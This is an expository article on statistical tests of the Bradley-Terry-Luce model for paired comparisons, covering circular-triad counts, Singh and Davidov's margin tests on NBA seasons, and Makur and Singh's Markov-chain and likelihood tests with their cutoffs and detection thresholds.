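Mosteller applied his test to the 1948 American League baseball season, in which eight clubs played about 22 games per pair. The statistic was 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, a close fit. He found that other baseball data usually fitted too well, with less scatter than chance alone should produce. One explanation suggested to him was the mixture of home and away games. If a club wins 75% of its home games and 25% of its away games against an opponent, and plays equal numbers of each, the variance of its total wins over k games is 3k/16, compared with k/4 if every game were 50-50. An unrecorded order effect can therefore shrink the statistic and hide some other departure from the model.

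He also calculated that, with three nearly equal items and 48 comparisons per pair, an error of 0.125 in one probability raises the rejection rate only from 5% to about 16%. The test is sensitive to items that differ in more than one respect, so that distances on a single scale do not add up. It is poor at distinguishing the normal curve from other curves, and it may miss an item whose performances are unusually variable if it lies near the middle of the scale.

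Bradley proposed the likelihood-ratio test for BTL in 1954, and Dykstra extended it to unequal numbers of comparisons in 1960. Drawing on long experience with food and consumer tests, Bradley reports that BTL usually fits well, and that when it fails, one product often has a characteristic the others lack. But many of those good fits may reflect small samples, because a taste test with fifty or a hundred comparisons per pair would miss most departures of the 70-70-90 kind.

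Pooling different judges can also hide disagreement. In a small example of Bradley's, two judges compared pork from pigs on three diets. The diets won 1, 7 and 7 comparisons with one judge and 7, 5 and 3 with the other. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 suggest little preference among the diets. A separate likelihood-ratio test of whether the judges share the same strengths gives 8.50 on two degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.014. This chi-square approximation is rough because each judge compared each pair only five times. A test of fit on the pooled data could not examine the disagreement directly because it uses only the combined results for each pair.

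### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith took a different approach in 1940. They had one judge compare every pair of items once and counted the circular triads, the sets of three items that form a cycle. The count needs only the win totals. In any triad that is not circular, one item beats both others, and an item with w_i wins does so in w_i(w_i − 1)/2 triads. The number of circular triads among n items is therefore

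T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

Software documentation from the University of Tübingen reproduces their example, a dog's choices among six foods. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. In 15 of the 20 triads, one food beats both others, so the remaining five are circular. Six foods can produce at most eight circular triads, and coin tosses would produce five on average. Four of the dog's five circular triads include its choice of apple over meat, so reversing that choice would leave one.

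The null hypothesis of the test based on this count is that the judge chooses at random. A significant result means that there are fewer circular triads than random choice would be likely to produce, which is evidence that the judge has consistent preferences. Iida, in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, describes the test's use in sensory testing to check whether a judge is competent. With seven items, a judge passes at the 5% level with at most three circular triads, while random choice would produce almost nine on average. Bruss (2018) generalises the count to tournaments with numerical scores, with the null hypothesis that all players are equally skilful.

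Random choice is a BTL model with equal strengths, so the dog's five circular triads are not evidence against BTL, and a judge who passes Iida's check may still violate BTL. Only an excess of circular triads could be evidence against the model, since under it the probability that a triad is circular is at most one quarter. Even then the count is a weak test, because it depends only on the win totals, which a BTL fit reproduces, and ignores how lopsided each pair is. If we reduce each pair in the 70-30 cycle to its majority winner, we get one circular triad out of one, which three equal players would produce a quarter of the time. More comparisons per pair would not change that figure.

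### Many items and few comparisons per pair

The chi-square approximation requires many comparisons for each pair, not just a large total. Fang and colleagues note that machine-learning datasets can have hundreds of thousands of items with sparse comparisons among them, so the approximation often fails in the BTL model's largest current applications.

If 100 equally strong players each play every other player once, a general pairwise model can fit all 4,950 games perfectly by giving each winner a probability of 1, while BTL gives the winner about one half. Each pair therefore adds about 2 log 2, or 1.39, to the likelihood-ratio statistic whoever wins, and the total comes to about 6,760. The test compares this total with a chi-square distribution with 4,851 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 4,851 and a standard deviation of 99, so it would reject a true BTL model practically every time.

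Correcting the threshold would not fix this statistic. With one game per pair, the maximised likelihood of the general pairwise model is always 1, and that of the BTL model depends only on the win totals. Reversing a cycle of results leaves every total unchanged, so G² doesn't change either. A single round-robin with strong cycles therefore has the same G² as one with no pattern if their win totals match.

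Ten games per pair are still too few with this many players. An evenly matched pair then contributes about 1.06 on average, instead of the 1 expected under the chi-square approximation. The excess of 0.06 per pair hardly matters in one triangle, but over 4,950 pairs it adds about 300 to the test statistic, which is three times the standard deviation of the approximating chi-square distribution. A nominal 5% test would therefore reject a true model with equal strengths about 90% of the time.

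Pearson's statistic has the right average contribution when the win probabilities are known, but a few upsets in mismatched pairs can dominate the total. For example, if BTL gives a player a 99% chance of winning a single game and the player loses, that game adds 99 to the statistic. If two equal players meet once, the contribution is 1 whoever wins, so the result carries no information about fit. Dykstra suggested leaving out pairs with very few comparisons and subtracting one degree of freedom for each. This works when only a few pairs are affected, but in a sparse dataset it would remove most of the evidence.

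### Singh and Davidov's tests

Singh and Davidov avoid part of the problem by using margins of victory. Their statistic is a weighted sum of squared gaps between the observed and fitted margins. If the errors in the margins are normal with variance σ², the statistic divided by σ² has an exact chi-square distribution, however few games each pair has played. This distribution doesn't depend on the scores, because adding score differences to the margins shifts the fitted values by the same amounts and leaves the gaps unchanged. The same threshold therefore works for the whole composite null hypothesis.

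If the errors are not normally distributed, a pair's average margin is close to normal only after many games. The versions of the test restricted to well-sampled pairs also address this problem, and they still use all the data to fit the model.

They compared the basic version with the circular-triad count in a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and normal errors. The departure changed the expected margins of five of the 435 pairs, one by two units and four by one. The power, or probability of detecting the departure, was as follows.

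| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Circular triads, using only the majority winner of each pair | 0.078 |
| Triads whose average margins have a sum significantly different from zero | 0.496 |
| Residual statistic | 0.818 |

Using margins instead of majorities raises the value from 0.078 to 0.496, but this doesn't help someone whose data record only wins and losses. Fitting all the pairs together raises it further, to 0.818.

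The squared errors in the margins add up to 8 in the simulation above. Another of their simulations, with the same design, tests a departure for which they add up to 8.4. Their theory implies that this departure should be slightly easier to detect, but the reported power is only 0.456. At least one of the two reported powers is probably a mistake.

Singh and Davidov average the squared gaps over all pairs, letting the number of items n grow while the number of comparisons per pair k stays fixed. Under the null hypothesis, the average approaches σ²/k. A departure from the null adds ψ², the average squared size of the part of the margins that no scores can reproduce. The average varies by chance by about 2σ²/(nk), so the test can detect a departure only if ψ² is at least comparable to that. If the departure consists of cyclic triads of bounded size, their number must grow at least as fast as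 n for the test to detect it.

For example, suppose each of the three margins in a single triangle is off by one unit, σ is one, and every pair has ten comparisons. The triangle then adds 30 to the chi-square value. The standard deviation of that value is about 28 with 30 items but about 198 with 200 items, so the same triangle becomes undetectable. When each pair has only one comparison, there are also no repeated games from which to estimate σ². Singh and Davidov then estimate it from items they assume to be free of cycles, which requires specifying beforehand which items might be in cycles.

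Their real data come from nine National Basketball Association seasons between 2015–16 and 2024–25, excluding 2019–20 because of the pandemic. The test rejects the null hypothesis with a p-value below 0.0002 in eight seasons, and the p-value for 2023–24 is 0.045. A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed.

The rejections are strong evidence that no fixed scores fit a season's results with independent errors of equal variance. They are weaker evidence of rock-paper-scissors relations among the teams, because changes in team strength during the season can also cause a rejection.

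Singh and Davidov also tried to identify the teams involved by removing teams from observed cycles until no cycles remained. For 2023–24, this gave a list of 12 of the 30 teams. But equal teams also form cycles by chance, and the procedure counts a pair that split its games evenly as fitting a cycle in either direction, so the list is not reliable evidence about individual teams. The season-to-season figures support this caution. A team on the list had a 51% chance of being on it the next season, against 39% for a team not on it. When they tested the listed teams on resampled data from the following season, the rejection rate at the 5% level ranged from 2% to 70%. For 2017–18, they report rejection rates of 61% at the 5% level and 27% at the 10% level. At least one of these rates must be wrong, because any result significant at 5% is also significant at 10%.

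To extend the method to wins and losses, they replace each average margin with an observed win rate and each fitted margin with the fitted BTL probability:

Σ k_ij (observed win rate − fitted probability)²

with each pair counted once. For the 70-30 cycle the sum is 12, exactly a quarter of Pearson's 48. The difference is that Pearson's statistic divides each squared gap by p(1 − p), the variance of a single result, which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a 99-to-1 match. Without that division, even pairs dominate the sum, and its distribution under BTL depends on the unknown strengths. A tester can no longer use one threshold for every BTL model, as with normal margins. Singh and Davidov report that preliminary experiments with this version went well, but they regard it as not fully satisfactory because it ignores the binary nature of the data.

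## How is the composite test formulated and computed?

Makur and Singh use a different statistic for wins and losses, though its distribution under BTL also depends on the unknown strengths. They define a distance between a set of win probabilities and the BTL model, estimate it from the data, and reject the model if the estimate is too large.

### Keeping the alternative at a distance

The alternative hypothesis as stated so far includes models arbitrarily close to BTL, so no test can do better than a coin toss in the worst case. With 100 games per pair, for example, raising one win probability in a BTL triangle by one millionth changes the probability of any event by at most 0.0001, so the two error probabilities of any test sum to at least 0.9999. Smaller changes bring this lower bound as close to one as we like.

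Makur and Singh require models in the alternative hypothesis to be at least a distance ε from BTL. Models that are closer than ε but not exactly BTL belong to neither hypothesis, so the test's guarantees don't cover them.

The distance between a general pairwise model and a particular BTL model is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their win probabilities, counting every observed pair in both orders. The separation distance is the smallest such distance to any BTL model. Dividing it by the number of items n gives a figure that can be compared with ε. When every pair has been observed, this figure is close to the root-mean-square error of the best BTL approximation, so a value of 0.02 means the approximation's probabilities are typically off by about two percentage points.

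Dividing by n makes departures look smaller when the observation graph is sparse. With 100 items, departures of 0.1 on every observed pair give a value of about 0.1 if all pairs have been compared, but 0.032 if each item has been compared with only ten others. A single pair that departs from the model also adds little, as in Seshadri and Ugander's measure.

Finding the nearest BTL model means searching over all possible strengths. Makur and Singh avoid this search by using a quantity they can compute by solving linear equations.

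### A walk from losers to winners

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the states are the items. From item i, the chain moves to item j with probability

(1 − p_ij) / d

where 1 − p_ij is the probability that i loses to j when i is listed first. The chain therefore tends to move from losers to winners. It moves only between items that have met, and otherwise it stays where it is. The constant d is large enough to keep it in place at least half the time. This slows the chain down but does not affect the share of time it spends at each item in the long run. These shares are the stationary weights π_i, which sum to one.

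A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from i to j as often as from j to i, for every pair. With the factor 1/d left out, the condition is

π_i (1 − p_ij) = π_j (1 − p_ji)

Every BTL model satisfies this equation. If π_i is proportional to the strength a_i, the left-hand side is proportional to a_i a_j / (a_i + a_j), which stays the same when i and j are swapped. The stationary weights of a BTL model are therefore its strengths, rescaled to sum to one.

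Conversely, suppose that the chain is reversible and that p_ij + p_ji = 1 for every observed pair. Then 1 − p_ji equals p_ij, and the condition becomes π_i (1 − p_ij) = π_j p_ij. Solving for p_ij gives

p_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

which is the BTL formula with the stationary weights as strengths. So a general pairwise model is BTL on the observed pairs exactly when its chain is reversible and the listing order has no effect.

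Neither condition is enough alone. The three equal teams with a home advantage have a reversible chain, since all moves are equally likely, but p_ij + p_ji is not 1. Three players who beat one another in a circle with probability 0.7, wherever they play, satisfy p_ij + p_ji = 1, but their chain is not reversible because it moves around the circle more often in one direction than the other.

Makur and Singh combine the two conditions by multiplying out the formula for p_ij. Define the gap for each observed pair as

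g_ij = π_i − (π_i + π_j) p_ij

A model is BTL exactly when every gap is zero. In matrix form, this reads ΠP + PΠ = Q. Here Π has the stationary weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. P holds the win probabilities, with one half on the diagonal and zeros for unobserved pairs, and Q has the entry π_i in row i wherever P has a nonzero entry. (Makur and Singh's Q has π_j there instead, because their p_ij is the probability that j wins.)

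The gap is the net flow from i to j, minus π_j times the order effect p_ij + p_ji − 1. Squaring the gap produces a cross term. If we divide each squared gap by π_j and add up both orders, the cross terms cancel, because the net flow changes sign between the orders and the order effect does not. The weighted sum of squares therefore splits exactly into a part for loops and a part for listing order. Makur and Singh use this split in their proofs, but their test uses the unweighted sum, so we can't tell from a rejection alone whether loops or listing order caused it.

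### The triangle with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9

Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.9, whatever the order. In the long run the chain must leave each item as often as it arrives there. For A and B this means

0.4 π_A = 0.7 π_B + 0.9 π_C

π_B = 0.3 π_A + 0.7 π_C

The solution with weights that sum to one is 0.653 for A, 0.258 for B and 0.089 for C. The chain is at A nearly two-thirds of the time because A seldom loses. The table shows the flows between the items, again without the factor 1/d.

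| Pair | Flow in one direction | Flow back | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 0.196 | B to A: 0.181 | 0.015 |
| B and C | B to C: 0.077 | C to B: 0.062 | 0.015 |
| C and A | C to A: 0.080 | A to C: 0.065 | 0.015 |

The chain has a net flow of 0.015 from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A. These three flows have to be equal, since otherwise probability would accumulate at one of the items. If A beat C with probability 0.845 instead, as BTL requires, all three would be zero.

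The net flow can be computed from the two products in the loop rule. For this triangle, the products of win probabilities in the two directions are 0.081 and 0.049. Dividing their difference, 0.032, by 2.13, the constant that makes the weights sum to one, gives the net flow of 0.015. The chain moves from losers to winners, so the net flow follows the more likely circle, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

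### From the gaps to the nearest BTL model

Makur and Singh take the square root of the sum of all squared gaps and divide it by the largest stationary weight, π_max. The division is necessary because the weights sum to one, so they shrink as the number of items grows, and the gaps shrink with them. Their formal hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: g_ij = 0 for every observed pair.
- Alternative: √(Σ g_ij²) / (n π_max) is at least ε.

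A theorem justifies this substitute for the separation distance. Under the assumptions discussed below, the distance lies between c_1 and c_2 times √(Σ g_ij²) / π_max, where the constants c_1 and c_2 do not depend on n.

The proof of the upper bound uses the BTL model whose strengths are the stationary weights. Its probability for a pair differs from p_ij by g_ij / (π_i + π_j) in absolute value. The denominator is at least twice the smallest weight, so if the gaps g_ij are small, this model is close to the pairwise probabilities p_ij, and the nearest BTL model is at least as close.

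To prove the lower bound, Makur and Singh must show that the gaps are small whenever a BTL model is nearby. They treat listing order and reversibility separately. For reversibility, they look for the weights that bring the flows in the two directions closest to balance, and prove that the stationary weights give an imbalance larger by at most a constant factor.

Two triangles show how the substitute compares with the true distance, before division by n and with each pair counted in both orders.

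| Probabilities: A over B, B over C, A over C | √(Σ g_ij²) / π_max | Distance to nearest BTL model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The substitute is slightly too small in the first case and twice the distance in the second. Makur and Singh want to study how the detectable distance shrinks as data accumulate, and a constant factor like this doesn't affect that, but it does mean that ε is not an exact error in percentage points.

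The proof of the upper bound needs a small repair. The theorem covers only BTL models whose largest strength is at most 1/δ times the smallest, where δ sets how close the win probabilities may come to 0 or 1, but the ratio between stationary weights can exceed 1/δ. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.9, then 1/δ is 9 but A's weight is 15.5 times C's. The proof works if the theorem allows any ratio up to the bound that Makur and Singh assume for the stationary weights.

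### Estimating the squared gaps from results

The test statistic T estimates the sum of squared gaps. Multiplying out one squared gap gives

g_ij² = (π_i + π_j)² p_ij² − 2 π_i (π_i + π_j) p_ij + π_i²

Suppose for now that we know the stationary weights. The data for the pair are k_ij games with i listed first, and i won w_ij of them. The win rate w_ij / k_ij is an unbiased estimate of p_ij, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals p_ij, so we can substitute it directly for p_ij in the middle term.

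Squaring the win rate to estimate p_ij² would give a value that is too high on average, by p_ij (1 − p_ij) / k_ij. The excess is small for one pair but adds up over thousands. Makur and Singh instead use

w_ij (w_ij − 1) / (k_ij (k_ij − 1))

The estimate of p_ij² is the proportion of ordered pairs of different games between i and j in which i won both. Two different games are independent, so i wins both with probability p_ij², which makes the estimate unbiased. With seven wins in ten games, the estimate is 42/90, or 0.467, whereas the squared win rate is 0.49.

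The formula compares different games, so it divides by zero if there is only one. No other formula would help, because the average of any quantity computed from a single win or loss has the form a + b p_ij, which cannot equal p_ij² for every p_ij. Makur and Singh therefore leave out of T any pair with only one game in a given listing order, but that game's result still helps to estimate the stationary weights.

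This rule applies to each order separately. If every pair in a chess tournament meets twice with alternate colours, and the tester treats the two colour assignments separately, each order has one game and T is zero whatever the results. Pooling the two games would make T usable but hide any advantage from playing white.

In practice the weights are unknown. Makur and Singh put the observed win rates into the chain, compute its stationary weights and use these in place of the true ones. A little algebra shows what each pair then contributes to T:

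(observed gap)² − (π_i + π_j)² × r(1 − r) / (k_ij − 1)

where r is the win rate of i. The second part is an allowance for chance, which T subtracts from the squared gap. The table gives three examples in which listing order is ignored and each pair counts once.

| Wins: A over B, B over C, A over C | Games per pair | Squared gaps | Allowance for chance | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 30 | 100 | 0.0533 | 0.0028 | 0.0505 |
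| 70, 70, 90 | 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0025 | −0.0018 |
| 700, 700, 900 | 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

A negative T like the one in the second row is not unusual. For three equal players with 100 games per pair, T averages about −0.002 rather than zero. The weights are estimated from the same games as the win rates, so they fit about two-thirds of the chance variation, while T subtracts the full allowance for it. With 100 equal players who have all met, the weights fit only 2% of the variation, but this still lowers the average of T by about one standard deviation. The cutoff has to account for this shift, and a tester cannot simply reject BTL whenever T is positive.

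Two features of T affect what it can detect. First, the factor (π_i + π_j)² gives more weight to pairs with a strong item. In the triangle above, it is 0.83 for A against B but only 0.12 for B against C, so an error of a given size between the two weaker items adds much less to T. Second, a pair's weight doesn't depend on its number of games. Under BTL, a pair with two games adds random variation with a standard deviation about 70 times that of an otherwise identical pair with 100 games, so a few sparsely sampled pairs can obscure the evidence from the others.

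### The likelihood version

Makur and Singh's 2025 paper replaces the Markov chain with maximum likelihood. It covers all generalized Thurstone models, in which p_ij = F(s_i − s_j) for a known increasing curve F, such as the logistic curve of BTL or the normal curve of Thurstone–Mosteller. The alternative hypothesis uses the separation distance itself, requiring that the distance from the general pairwise model to every model with the chosen curve, divided by n, be at least ε.

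The test splits the results for each pair into two halves. The first half provides the fitted scores, and hence a fitted probability f_ij for each observed pair. The second half measures the misfit:

T = Σ [ w_ij (w_ij − 1) / (k_ij (k_ij − 1)) − 2 f_ij w_ij / k_ij + f_ij² ]

where w_ij and k_ij now count only games in the second half. This has the same structure as the 2024 statistic, but it estimates squared differences between probabilities, without the factor (π_i + π_j)². Errors among weak items therefore count as much as errors among strong ones.

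With unlimited data, the fitted scores would maximise the likelihood but not quite minimise the distance. A second theorem, which serves the same purpose as the earlier one, shows that the distance to the maximum-likelihood model is at most a constant multiple of the smallest distance.

Splitting the data makes the fitted probabilities independent of the games used to test them, which simplifies the proofs. It also reverses the bias, because even if BTL is true, the scores estimated from the first half are slightly wrong, and this error adds to the misfit measured on the second half. For 100 equal players and two equal halves, this raises the average of T by about one standard deviation.

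Splitting the data leaves only half for each task. In a simulation of the BTL case, with ten comparisons per pair in each order and 400 trials, the split version performed about as well as the 2024 test. A version that used all the data for both tasks had a lower sum of type I and type II error rates, but the paper's proofs do not cover it.

The two tests also differ in their assumptions.

| | 2024 test | 2025 test |
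|---|---|---|
| Model | BTL | Any generalized Thurstone model with a known curve |
| Win probabilities | Bounded away from 0 and 1 | Bounded away from 0 and 1 |
| Strengths or scores | Bounded ratio of largest to smallest stationary weight | Fitted scores within a fixed range |
| Observation graph | Connected, no bottlenecks, similar numbers of opponents | Connected, though the main bound does not need this |
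| Games needed for a pair to count in T | Two in a given order | Three in a given order |

The curve must also satisfy some smoothness conditions, which the logistic and normal curves do.

The main practical difference is in the conditions on the graph. Bottlenecks matter to the 2024 test because a chain that seldom crosses between two parts of the graph converges slowly, and small errors in the win rates can then cause large errors in the stationary weights. Makur and Singh prove that, whenever the win probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, the conditions hold for complete graphs and, with high probability, for random graphs in which the average number of opponents is a large enough multiple of log n.

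The 2024 theorem requires a very large number of games per pair when the comparison graph is a long ring. For 100 equal players, that number is more than ten billion times an unspecified constant. This reflects the proof technique rather than a real need for so much data, and the 2025 theorem covers the ring with no such requirement. The 2025 theorem also covers disconnected graphs, because T uses only score differences between items that have been compared.

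The main 2024 theorem also assumes that some item has at least (log n)^4 opponents. For 100 items this is about 450, but an item can have at most 99 opponents. Even a complete graph meets the condition only for very small n or for n above roughly 5,500. A weaker version of the theorem requires only log n opponents. For tournaments of ordinary size, the theory therefore describes how the test behaves as the data grow but doesn't supply a usable cutoff.

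### Cutoffs from simulated data

The formulas for the cutoff in both papers contain constants that nobody has calculated exactly, and the values that come out of the proofs may be far too large for a small tournament. Both papers therefore propose simulation:

1. Draw a set of strengths at random.
2. Simulate results from the BTL model with those strengths, using the same pairs and the same numbers of games as the real data.
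3. Compute T for the simulated results.
4. Repeat many times, and take the value that 95% of the simulated T's do not exceed.

The test rejects BTL if T for the real data is above this cutoff. The method also works when some pairs have many more games than others, a case not covered by the theorems on the detectable distance. The simulation in the 2024 experiments used 200 sets of strengths drawn uniformly between 0.05 and 1.05. The 2025 paper used 400 sets of scores, over a range in which the strongest possible item beats the weakest 98% of the time.

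The cutoff depends on how the tester draws the strengths, which is the method's weak point. For three equal players with 100 games per pair, the correct 5% cutoff for the 2024 statistic is about 0.0009. For the BTL model that best fits the 70, 70, 90 triangle, it is slightly below zero. A simulation that mixes many sets of strengths yields a single cutoff with an average false alarm rate of 5%, but the rate could be 1% for half the sets and 9% for the other half. A valid 5% test of the composite null hypothesis must have a rate of at most 5% for every set of strengths, and simulating a sample of them doesn't prove that.

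The 2025 paper includes checks for two arrangements of the scores. With all items equal, ten comparisons per pair in each order and between 15 and 45 items, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5%. When half the items had scores between −0.7 and −0.4 and the other half had the same scores with the sign reversed, the cutoff was almost the same as with evenly spread scores. These results are reassuring, but infinitely many other arrangements are possible.

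### Cutoffs from shuffled data

Makur and Singh (2024) also propose a cutoff that doesn't require choosing strengths. They shuffle the real results in ways that make no difference under BTL, compute T after each shuffle, and again take the 95th percentile of these values.

One kind of shuffle removes the effect of listing order. For each pair, it pools the games from both orders and randomly reassigns them, keeping the number of games in each order unchanged. Under BTL, the order has no effect, so every such reassignment is equally likely.

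The other kind of shuffle reverses loops. It starts a walk at a random item and draws one of that item's games at random. If the item lost, the walk moves to the winner, and if not, it draws again. The walk continues until it returns to the starting item. The shuffle then reverses each result along the loop. For example, if B beat A, C beat B and A beat C, the shuffle changes the results so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. It also reverses the listing order in each of these games.

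Reversing a loop preserves the win totals, and under BTL all sets of results with the same schedule and win totals are equally likely. If the shuffles drew evenly from all these sets, the false alarm rate would be at most 5% for every BTL model.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by seven games to three, so that every player has ten wins. These totals are possible only if A against B, B against C, and C against A all have the same score, x to 10 − x, where x can be anything from 0 to 10. For each x, the games can be arranged in (10 choose x)³ ways. The exact p-value is the share of all these arrangements that are at least as lopsided as seven to three in either direction, which is 9.5%. A 5% test would therefore not reject BTL unless the scores were at least eight to two. The chi-square approximation gives a p-value of 2.6% for the same data, which is too small because ten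 games per pair are too few for it to be accurate.

Makur and Singh leave the theory of their permutation test to future work, so nobody has proved that it has the right false alarm rate. Part of the argument is straightforward if we ignore listing order and assume that each of an item's games is equally likely to be drawn and that the walk never uses the same game twice. The walk then leaves an item through each game that item lost with equal probability. Reversing a loop doesn't change how many games any item has lost, so the walk is as likely to find the reversed loop afterwards as it was to find the original. The shuffle is therefore not biased towards any set of results.

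It is harder to say how many reversals are enough. Makur and Singh used n loop reversals per round in their experiments. If each round continues from the one before, as their description suggests, the early rounds still resemble the real data. When the data contain strong cycles, this resemblance raises the cutoff and makes the test less likely to reject.

Their simulations give some evidence that the shuffling works. For BTL data with 10 to 100 items, the cutoffs from shuffling closely matched those from simulated data, and the two methods also agreed on real cricket and American football results. They then simulated data from a model that has a clear ranking but is not BTL: items had a fixed order, and the earlier item in any pair won 72% of the time, however far apart the two were. Reversing loops and shuffling the listing order together gave roughly the same cutoff as for BTL data, so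 the loop reversals had removed the departure from BTL. Shuffling only the listing order did not remove it, and the cutoff was close to the 95% point of T for the unshuffled data, so a test with that cutoff would seldom have rejected BTL even though it was clearly wrong.

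## How large a departure can the test detect, and with how much data?

A cutoff limits false alarms. For a given cutoff, how often the test detects data that violate the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model depends on the size of the departure, the number of items n, the number of games per pair k, and which pairs have played. Makur and Singh study the worst case.

### Minimax risk and the critical threshold

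For a fixed set of observed pairs, number of games and distance ε, a test's risk is its highest type I error probability over all BTL models plus its highest type II error probability over all general pairwise models at a distance of at least ε. The minimax risk is the smallest risk that any test can achieve. When it is near one, no test does much better than a coin toss.

The risk falls as ε grows, because the alternative hypothesis then contains only models further from BTL. The critical threshold is the smallest ε at which the risk is at most one half. One half is arbitrary, and another value between 0 and 1 would change only constant factors.

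For complete graphs, Makur and Singh prove that the critical threshold lies between two constant multiples of

1 / √(nk)

where k counts the games of each pair in each listing order. The proof assumes that win probabilities keep a fixed margin from 0 and 1, that k is at least 2, and that the observation graph is well connected, as a complete graph is. The constants may depend on the margin but not on n or k, and nobody has calculated them exactly.

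With 100 items and ten games in each order, 1/√(nk) is 0.032. On a complete graph, ε is close to the root-mean-square departure per pair, so an ε of 0.032 corresponds to every win probability being about three percentage points away from the best BTL approximation. The win rate of a single pair over its 20 games has a standard error of about 11 points. The test can detect departures too small to detect from any one pair's games, but it needs 99,000 games across all pairs.

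A distance of 0.032 can also come from fewer, larger departures. Fifty pairs that are each off by 32 percentage points are as far from BTL as 4,950 pairs that are each off by 3.2. In both cases the squared departures, counted in both orders, total about 10. A single pair can contribute at most 2, so the guarantee at this threshold never covers one aberrant pair, however extreme. A simpler check, such as looking for 20–0 results, might still find it. If all the players are equal, a given pair has about a two-in-a-million chance of finishing 20–0 in either direction, and the chance that any of the 4,950 pairs does so is about 1%.

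### Why pooling the pairs works

The scaling follows from how the statistic in Makur and Singh's 2025 paper adds up noisy estimates. It sums over about n² ordered pairs, and each term estimates a squared departure with a chance error of order 1/k. The errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms, to about n/k. The squared departures add up to n²ε², which exceeds n/k when ε is larger than 1/√(nk).

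The tester also has to estimate the n strengths. The resulting squared errors in the fitted probabilities add up to about n/k as well, so on a complete graph, not knowing the strengths increases the smallest detectable departure by only a constant factor.

The hard part of the proof is controlling these errors when the data do not follow BTL, because the estimates then have no true strengths to approach. Makur and Singh measure the errors relative to the strengths that maximum likelihood would give with unlimited data. They then bound the statistic's mean and variance under both hypotheses and apply Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity lies m or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/m². If ε is a large enough multiple of 1/√(nk), some cutoff separates the two hypotheses with the required error probabilities.

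An idealised case shows the rough size of the constant. Suppose the tester knows that all 100 players would be equal under BTL, and each pair plays ten games in each order. The statistic then has a standard deviation of about 3.7, and the two error probabilities sum to one half when every pair's win probability differs from 50% by about 2.2 percentage points. A tester who has to estimate the players' strengths can generally detect only larger departures.

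### Departures that no test can find

To show that no other test could do much better, Makur and Singh place a departure from the model at random. Under the null hypothesis, the two items in every pair are equally likely to win. Under the alternative, they split the items into two halves, match each item in the first half with a random partner in the second, and raise its probability of beating that partner from 1/2 to 1/2 + η. All other pairs stay even. With 100 items, each item has one altered pair and 98 even ones, so no choice of strengths can account for the change.

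A tester who knew the matching could pool the 1,000 games of the 50 altered pairs. If η were 0.08, the pooled win rate would be five standard errors from one half. But the tester doesn't know which of the roughly 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible matchings is real.

The proof averages the distribution of the results over all matchings and compares this average with the null hypothesis. The difference depends on how many pairs two random matchings have in common, which is one on average, however many items there are. With 100 items and ten games in each order, this calculation shows that the error probabilities of any test sum to at least one half when η is 0.08. So with 20 games per pair, no test can reliably detect fifty pairs with 58–42 odds among 4,950.

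In general, the hidden departure is undetectable when η is below a constant multiple of 1/√k. Its normalised distance from BTL is about η/√n, so the lower bound on the critical threshold is a constant multiple of 1/√(nk), like the upper bound.

### Graphs with fewer pairs

The 2025 paper also gives bounds for sparser observation graphs. The table omits constant factors. In the grid, each item is compared with four neighbours, and the grid wraps round at its borders.

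| Observation graph | Upper bound on the critical threshold | Lower bound | Same dependence on n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(nk) | yes |
| Fixed number of opponents per item | 1/√(nk) | 1/(n√k) | no |
| Single loop | 1/√(nk) | 1/(n√k) | no |
| Grid | 1/√(nk) | 1/(n^(7/8) √k) | no |

The bounds match in k for every graph, but they match in n only for the complete graph.

The identical upper bounds do not mean that a test on a loop is as sensitive as one on a complete graph, because the distance is divided by n however few pairs were observed. Let d be the number of opponents per item and r the root-mean-square departure per observed pair. There are nd ordered pairs, so their squared departures add up to ndr². This equals n²ε², and hence

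r = ε √(n/d)

Substituting 1/√(nk) for ε gives r = 1/√(dk). The next table shows this value for ten games in each order.

| Opponents per item | r with 100 items | r with 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| All the others | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Adding items to a complete graph gives every existing item more opponents and therefore more games. If each item has a fixed number of opponents d, a new item adds one strength to estimate but only d/2 pairs, so the guarantee per pair doesn't improve.

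That is a limit of the proven guarantee, and a test designed for the particular graph may do better. On a single loop, a test can add up the observed log-odds and check whether the sum is too far from zero. If the pairs are nearly even and each departs from the nearest BTL model by three points, a 5% test rejects BTL 80% of the time with roughly 2,200 games in total, whether the loop has three items or 100. For 100 items that is 22 games per pair, and with that much data the general guarantee works only for departures of about 20 points. So when each pair has enough games for the log-odds to be reliable, the lower bound for the loop, rather than the general guarantee, has the right dependence on n. This doesn't make a single bad pair easier to find in a long loop, because the nearest BTL model spreads its error over all the pairs and r becomes small.

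If the grid has an even number of items per side, we can raise its lower bound from the one in the table to 1/(n^(3/4) √k). The proof divides the graph into loops that share no edges and tilts each loop in a random direction, and it gives a stronger bound when the loops are short and numerous. Makur and Singh use the rows and columns of the grid, which are loops of √n items. We can instead colour the grid's squares like a chessboard and use the four edges around each black square as a loop. Every edge borders exactly one black square, so these loops cover the whole graph, and the same theorem then gives the larger bound.

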